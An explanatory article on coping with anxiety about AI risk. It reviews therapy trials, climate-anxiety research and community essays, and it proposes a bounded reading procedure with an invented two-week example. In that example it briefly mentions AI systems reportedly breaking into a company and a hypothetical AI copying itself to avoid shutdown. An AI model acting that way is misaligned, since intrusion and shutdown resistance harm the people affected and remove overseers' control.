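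Chatbots make reassurance very easy to get. In The Straits Times' *Your chatbot isn't a therapist*, clinicians at an academic medical centre point out that friends eventually lose patience with someone who keeps asking the same question. This hurts, but it prompts many people to get professional help. A chatbot will keep answering, however often the person asks. The clinicians have seen some patients benefit from pasting in a "speed bump", a set of instructions that tells the chatbot to withhold reassurance about particular worries.

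People's beliefs about worry matter too. According to *A cognitive model of pathological worry*, someone who thinks that worry helps has less motivation to stop, and someone who thinks it is uncontrollable may not try. The woman in New Hampshire seems to have had the first belief. But the paper adds that people may sometimes come up with such beliefs afterwards, to explain why they worried.

Not all fear of AI is a mistake of this sort. *Towards a model of uncertainty distress in the context of Coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) covers situations where the threat and the uncertainty are both real. It proposes that people who tolerate uncertainty badly then see the situation as even more uncertain and threatening, and find the uncertainty itself more unpleasant. On this view, the teacher's distress doesn't show that she has misjudged the danger. Even if the danger is real, though, her worrying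 may not do any good.

### What treatment can do

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches people to question frightening thoughts and to change what they do when anxious. *Psychotherapies for Generalized Anxiety Disorder in Adults* (Papola, Miguel and colleagues, 2023) combined 65 randomized trials with 5,048 participants to compare CBT with other treatments, including behaviour therapy, in which patients repeatedly face situations or sensations that make them anxious until the fear weakens.

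Two smaller trials tested briefer methods. Krzikalla, Buhlmann and colleagues (2024), in *Worry Postponement From the Metacognitive Perspective*, asked patients to save their worrying for a set time later in the day and limit it to 30 minutes. Wahlund, Spångberg and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of a brief online intervention in reducing excessive worry*, gave 55 people an online programme, about half of them with a therapist's support, and put another 27 on a waiting list.

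| Treatment | Comparison | Reduction in symptoms (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| CBT, at the end of treatment | Usual care | 0.74 |
| CBT, 3 to 12 months later | Usual care | 0.60 |
| Behaviour therapy | Waiting list | 0.59 |
| Postponing worry, patients with GAD | Waiting list | 0.82 |
| Online programme | Waiting list | 0.96 |

If symptom scores follow a bell curve, a reduction of 0.74 standard deviations means the average patient ended CBT with milder symptoms than about 77% of patients in usual care. Papola and colleagues judged only 11 of the 65 trials to be at low risk of bias. But CBT still did better than usual care when they left out the worst trials, and it was the only treatment that was clearly better than usual care months later.

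The larger figures in the last two rows don't mean that the brief methods work better than CBT, because people on waiting lists tended to do worse than people in usual care. By Papola and colleagues' estimates, CBT's advantage over a waiting list would be about 1.0. The result for behaviour therapy is also very uncertain, and the true effect could be close to zero.

The trial of postponed worry is the most useful for the teacher because she could try the method herself. Patients had two sessions with a therapist, with six days of practice in between, and wrote a sentence to use when a worry came up, such as "Another worry arises, I acknowledge it, and now I let it go." They didn't try to suppress the thought. The exercise was meant to show them that they could choose whether to pursue a worry, even though they couldn't choose whether it came. On a questionnaire scored from 16 to 80, average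 worry fell from 63 to 54 among treated GAD patients and from 65 to 62 among those on the waiting list.

The method didn't clearly help a second group, 35 people with an intense fear of illness. This matters because fear of one particular catastrophe may resemble fear of one disease more than the varied worries of GAD. Krzikalla and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which postponing worry made no difference for GAD patients. So the teacher can reasonably try it for a week, but she shouldn't blame herself if it fails.

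Wahlund and colleagues' programme worked about as well without a therapist's support as with it, which is encouraging for people who can't get therapy. But the trial had fewer than 30 people in each group, so it could have missed a real difference.

Therapists often treat OCD with exposure and response prevention, in which a patient faces what frightens her and then refrains from doing whatever she usually does for relief. A person afraid of AI might read one alarming article and then not look for a comforting one. Unlike exposure to a spider, which can teach someone that the spider won't hurt her, reading can't teach this person that AI is safe. But she may learn that she can think "this might happen" and still cook dinner. Reading a frightening book for hours isn't exposure in this sense if she is reading to feel better.

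### What climate anxiety suggests

All these trials recruited people for an anxiety disorder or for excessive worry, not for fear of AI. They show that treatment can reduce worry, but they don't show how well it works when informed people share the patient's fear and nobody can tell her it is groundless.

Climate change is a closer comparison. In the report carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, the sociologist Sherry Turkle compares distress about AI with depression about the climate. People feel that something is deeply wrong and that nothing they do will help, so the depression becomes vague and general. The comparison isn't exact, since scientists agree much more about the causes of climate change than about the danger from AI.

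In 2021 the psychotherapist Caroline Hickman and her colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. They found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. People can therefore worry a great deal about a real danger, and many of them still manage their lives.

Therapists and campaigners often recommend action as a remedy. Sarah Schwartz and her colleagues tested this in a 2022 study of 284 American students. Students whose thoughts and feelings about climate change got in the way of their lives tended to have more symptoms of depression. This link was weaker among those who took part in collective action, such as campaigning with a group. The study found no such difference for private actions, such as saving energy at home.

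Schwartz and her colleagues surveyed everyone only once, so they couldn't show that collective action protected anybody. Students who were less depressed may have had more energy for meetings, and being with other people may help more than working for the cause. The study gives the teacher modest support for doing one useful thing with other people, but no reason to expect that a campaign would cure her anxiety.

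The woman in New Hampshire uses an app called 5 Calls to ask elected officials for stronger AI safeguards, and her therapist helped her by reminding her that some things are beyond her control. She can make a call and still accept that she doesn't control the result. But if she had to keep calling until she felt safe, calling would become another form of checking.

### How much should a frightened person look?

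People who write about living with this fear disagree about whether to face it or step back. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, an essay by a parent of a small child who thinks humanity's chance of survival may be only 3% or 5%, rejects any approach that depends on not thinking about the danger. The writer asks whether someone who never thinks about the danger is any better off than someone who doesn't believe in it. The writer accepts easing a painful feeling by changing the world or making one's beliefs more accurate, but not by believing something false or using distractions that make one worse at dealing with the problem.

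The writer advises spending some, but not all, of one's time looking at the frightening claim, and recommends exposure and response prevention to readers who can think of nothing else. Much of the essay is about letting sadness or dread exist alongside good meals and time with one's child. The writer also notices a temptation to become more certain of doom, because certainty can be easier to bear than doubt and makes further bad news hurt less. If so, intolerance of uncertainty could make someone too pessimistic as well as too hopeful.

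*Consider chilling out in 2028* raises a different worry, that fear may be shaping the belief. Its author, a member of the LessWrong community since 2011, thinks the danger from AI is a real concern. But the author suspects that some people carry an old pain, perhaps from infancy, that makes the whole world seem terrible, and that when such people meet, they confirm one another's fears. Their dread could then keep rising for years without events getting any worse. The essay, written in mid-2025, asks the community to stop and reconsider in January 2028 if things still feel much the same.

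The author offers no data for this theory and admits that it might be hard to disprove. The theory also couldn't show that the danger is unreal, because a frightened person may be right. But if her fear would have convinced her whether or not the danger was real, her conviction is almost no evidence that it is.

Reaching the review date without a catastrophe is weaker evidence against the risk than it seems. The first commenter on the essay said that most people who expect powerful AI soon have 2032 to 2037 in mind, and don't expect anything particularly terrible by 2028. Suppose the teacher thinks that if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, there is a 90% chance that things will still seem all right in January 2028, and that if it isn't, they certainly will. If things do seem all right then, her estimate should fall only from 5% to about 4.5%. The review date could still be a good time to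 ask whether constant alarm has done her or anyone else any good.

Therapists are more inclined to tell people to step back. In CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), the therapists Jenny and Justin Matthews advise people who are anxious about AI to limit how much they read and watch about it and to focus on what they can control. Justin Matthews says people who are curious about AI should go ahead and research it, but people who are worried shouldn't give in to the fear.

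This is good advice for someone who has already spent ten evenings searching, but if everyone followed it, most worried people would never examine the reason for their worry. The purpose of the reading is a better guide than whether fear prompted it. The teacher may learn something despite her fear if she can name a question and stop when her time is up, but she is checking if she can stop only when she feels safe.

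Jenny Matthews also suggests putting one's energy into things one controls until there is "more concrete, undeniable information". This is sensible advice for daily life, but it would fail as a rule for deciding when to take a danger seriously, because undeniable evidence of this danger might come too late.

The therapists and the *Slow Guide* disagree partly because they have different people in mind. The therapists are addressing people overwhelmed by worry, while the *Slow Guide* says most people hardly look at frightening claims at all. Both positions could allow someone to set aside a few hours to examine a claim closely and then stop.

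### A procedure for reading

The teacher can plan her reading to answer a question without letting it become a habit of checking. Before she starts, she can write down her current range for the risk and what she would do differently if it were lower or higher. She will then know which findings would matter. She can also compare her later conclusion with what she wrote, since she may not remember how calm or frightened she was when she wrote it.

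In *Leave a Line of Retreat* (2008), an essay on LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky recommended that someone afraid of a conclusion first work out what she would do if it were true, without deciding yet whether it is. Losing a job, for example, is often less frightening once you have calculated how long your savings would last. A person who knows she could carry on has less need to argue the conclusion away. The teacher can't plan for life after extinction, but before she opens the book, she can plan how she would live if she came to think the risk was 30%.

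There is little evidence for this step. In *The power of positive thinking*, people with generalised anxiety disorder practised replacing worries with other thoughts. Their worry fell equally in every version of the training. There was no untreated group, so they might have improved anyway. Positive thoughts are also not quite what Yudkowsky had in mind.

She then sets a time limit for each session and finishes a few hours before bed, so that she has time to do other things before she tries to sleep. She should stop when the time is up rather than when she feels better. If she always reads until she is relieved, she will learn that relief comes from reading. Worries that come up between sessions can wait for a fixed 20-minute slot in the early evening.

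She gives equal time to the best case on each side, and chooses both texts before reading either so that her mood after the first doesn't affect her choice of the second. Thinking seriously about a different outcome can make the first outcome seem less convincing, as in the experiments on imagined outcomes.

She also has to decide which claims to check and how. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often stayed on a page and studied it closely, so a professional-looking site could fool them. The fact-checkers soon left the page to look up the organization behind it in other sources, a method Wineburg and McGrew called lateral reading. The fact-checkers reached better conclusions in less time.

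Anastasia Kozyreva, Wineburg and two colleagues later made it part of a skill they call "critical ignoring", choosing what to ignore and where to spend one's limited attention. They also recommend removing temptations (by deleting an app, for example) and not responding to people who spread falsehoods or abuse. For the teacher, critical ignoring means leaving most articles about AI unread, including reassuring ones. When she does check a claim, she should search for the author or organization in plain words, because copying an article's phrases led many people in Aslett and colleagues' experiments to unreliable sites.

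After the last session, she makes no large decisions for 30 days, much as Ann removed the very risky bets before she looked. Then she stops reading about the subject until an event she has named in advance occurs. The event should be specific enough that she doesn't have to follow the news every day to know whether it has happened. She can ask her sister to tell her when it does.

Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and the evidence for its parts is uneven:

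| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Write down a range and what would change | Reasoning only |
| Picture coping with the worst answer | Reasoning; one loosely related study with an unclear result |
| Limit sessions and avoid bedtime | Reasoning only |
| Save worries for a fixed slot | Trials, with mixed results |
| Give both sides equal time | Experiments on imagining other outcomes |
| Read laterally | Studies of people judging websites |
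| Make no large decision for 30 days | A mathematical result, if she keeps to the rule |
| Stop until a named event | Reasoning, by analogy with response prevention |

### Two weeks in October

Suppose the teacher starts on Monday 12 October 2026. Her estimate is 5% and her range is 1% to 10%. She writes that if her estimate fell below 1%, she would stop following the subject. Within the range, she would give the risk some weight when she votes and write to her representative once to ask for independent testing of AI systems. Above 10%, she would join a group that campaigns for such testing and spend two hours a month on its work. She also notes that she has been worrying for about 30 minutes a day.

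She decides to stop the project if she sleeps less than six hours three nights in a row, or if she reads about AI outside her sessions on two days. The numbers below are invented to show how the plan works.

| Dates | What she does | Minutes in total | Written estimate | Minutes of worry a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 12 Oct | Writes down her range and plan | 30 | 5% | 30 |
| Tue 13 Oct | Pictures living with a high estimate | 20 | 5% | 30 |
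| Wed 14 – Fri 16 Oct | Reads the book's main argument | 135 | 9% | 50 |
| Sat 17 – Sun 18 Oct | Doesn't read | 0 | 9% | 40 |
| Mon 19 – Wed 21 Oct | Reads the sceptics' case | 135 | 5% | 35 |
| Thu 22 Oct | Checks three claims | 60 | 7% | 30 |
| Fri 23 Oct | Writes down her conclusion | 20 | 7% | 25 |
| Sat 24 – Sun 25 Oct | Doesn't read | 0 | 7% | 20 |

She reads for 45 minutes a day, starting at half past four. On Tuesday, before she reads anything, she imagines that she has come to believe the risk is 30%. She would still teach, because her pupils would still need her. She would see her parents more often, and she would want to tell her sister how she felt.

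By Friday the book has convinced her, and the danger feels more like 30% than 5%. She writes down the 30% too, but keeps it separate from her estimate. She thinks a skilled author would convince her half the time even if the danger weren't real, so by the earlier table her estimate should rise only to about 9%.

She then reads the sceptics' reasons as the 2023 adversarial collaboration reported them, and these convince her as well. If she judges both sides equally well, the second result cancels the first, and she is back at 5%. She also has to admit that she is easy to convince on this subject. But she now knows where the two sides disagree, and she has doubts about whether people would fail to stop a dangerous system.

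On Thursday she gives three claims 20 minutes each. Someone has told her that half of AI researchers expect extinction. She looks up the survey and finds that half of those who answered actually gave it a chance of 10% or more. She then checks whether AI systems broke into another company in July, and finds that several independent outlets describe it. She hadn't counted this incident before, so she applies the ratio of 1.5 used earlier for incidents of this kind, which raises her estimate from 5% to about 7%. The third claim is that developers can't choose an AI system's goals precisely. She can't settle it in 20 minutes, so she writes "don't know" and leaves it.

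Her final estimate is 7%, reached in 6 hours and 40 minutes, less than half the time reading the whole book would have taken. Since 7% is inside her range, she keeps the plan she made on the first Monday. On Friday she writes to her representative. If her estimate had been 12%, she would have waited until 22 November to decide whether to join the campaign, and by then the book would have been less vivid.

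She names two events that would make her look again. One is an independent tester finding that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down. The other is an election in which the candidates differ on AI. Her sister agrees to tell her if the first happens.

The two weeks might easily go worse. If her worry is still at 50 minutes a day on the second Sunday, or she is reading forum threads at midnight on Thursday, she should stop, even if she hasn't read the sceptics' case. If that leaves her knowing only the frightening side, she can ask her sister to read the rest and tell her the main objections once.

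### When to stop and get help

According to CBS News, Jenny Matthews considers it reasonable to be concerned about AI, but looks at whether the worry is taking over a client's daily life. Justin Matthews describes people who are so occupied with catastrophic thoughts that they are no longer present with their friends and family. The teacher should stop reading and talk to a doctor or therapist if worry keeps her from sleeping, working, eating or looking after other people for more than about two weeks, or if she repeatedly tries to stop checking and can't. Two weeks is only a rule of thumb. Clinicians usually diagnose generalized anxiety disorder after at least six months of excessive worry on most days, but people don't need a diagnosis to ask for help.

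People with OCD or an anxiety disorder should probably talk to their therapist before trying any reading plan, because a schedule with written estimates and lists of claims to check could become a compulsion for them.

For physical symptoms of anxiety, such as a tight chest or trouble breathing, Jenny Matthews suggests naming five things you can see, four you can feel, three you can hear, two you can smell and one you can taste. This can help you turn your attention from imagined scenes to the room you are in. The exercise can't show what is causing the symptoms, so new or severe chest pain or breathlessness needs urgent medical attention.

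Anyone who thinks about suicide, or feels that there is no point in living because the world will end anyway, should contact a crisis line or emergency services straight away. The *Slow Guide*, whose author expects disaster, warns that people make more negative predictions when they are depressed, and that believing in doom and feeling low can reinforce each other. Someone who is depressed can therefore wait until she is better to estimate the risk. A therapist can help her sleep without knowing whether AI is dangerous.
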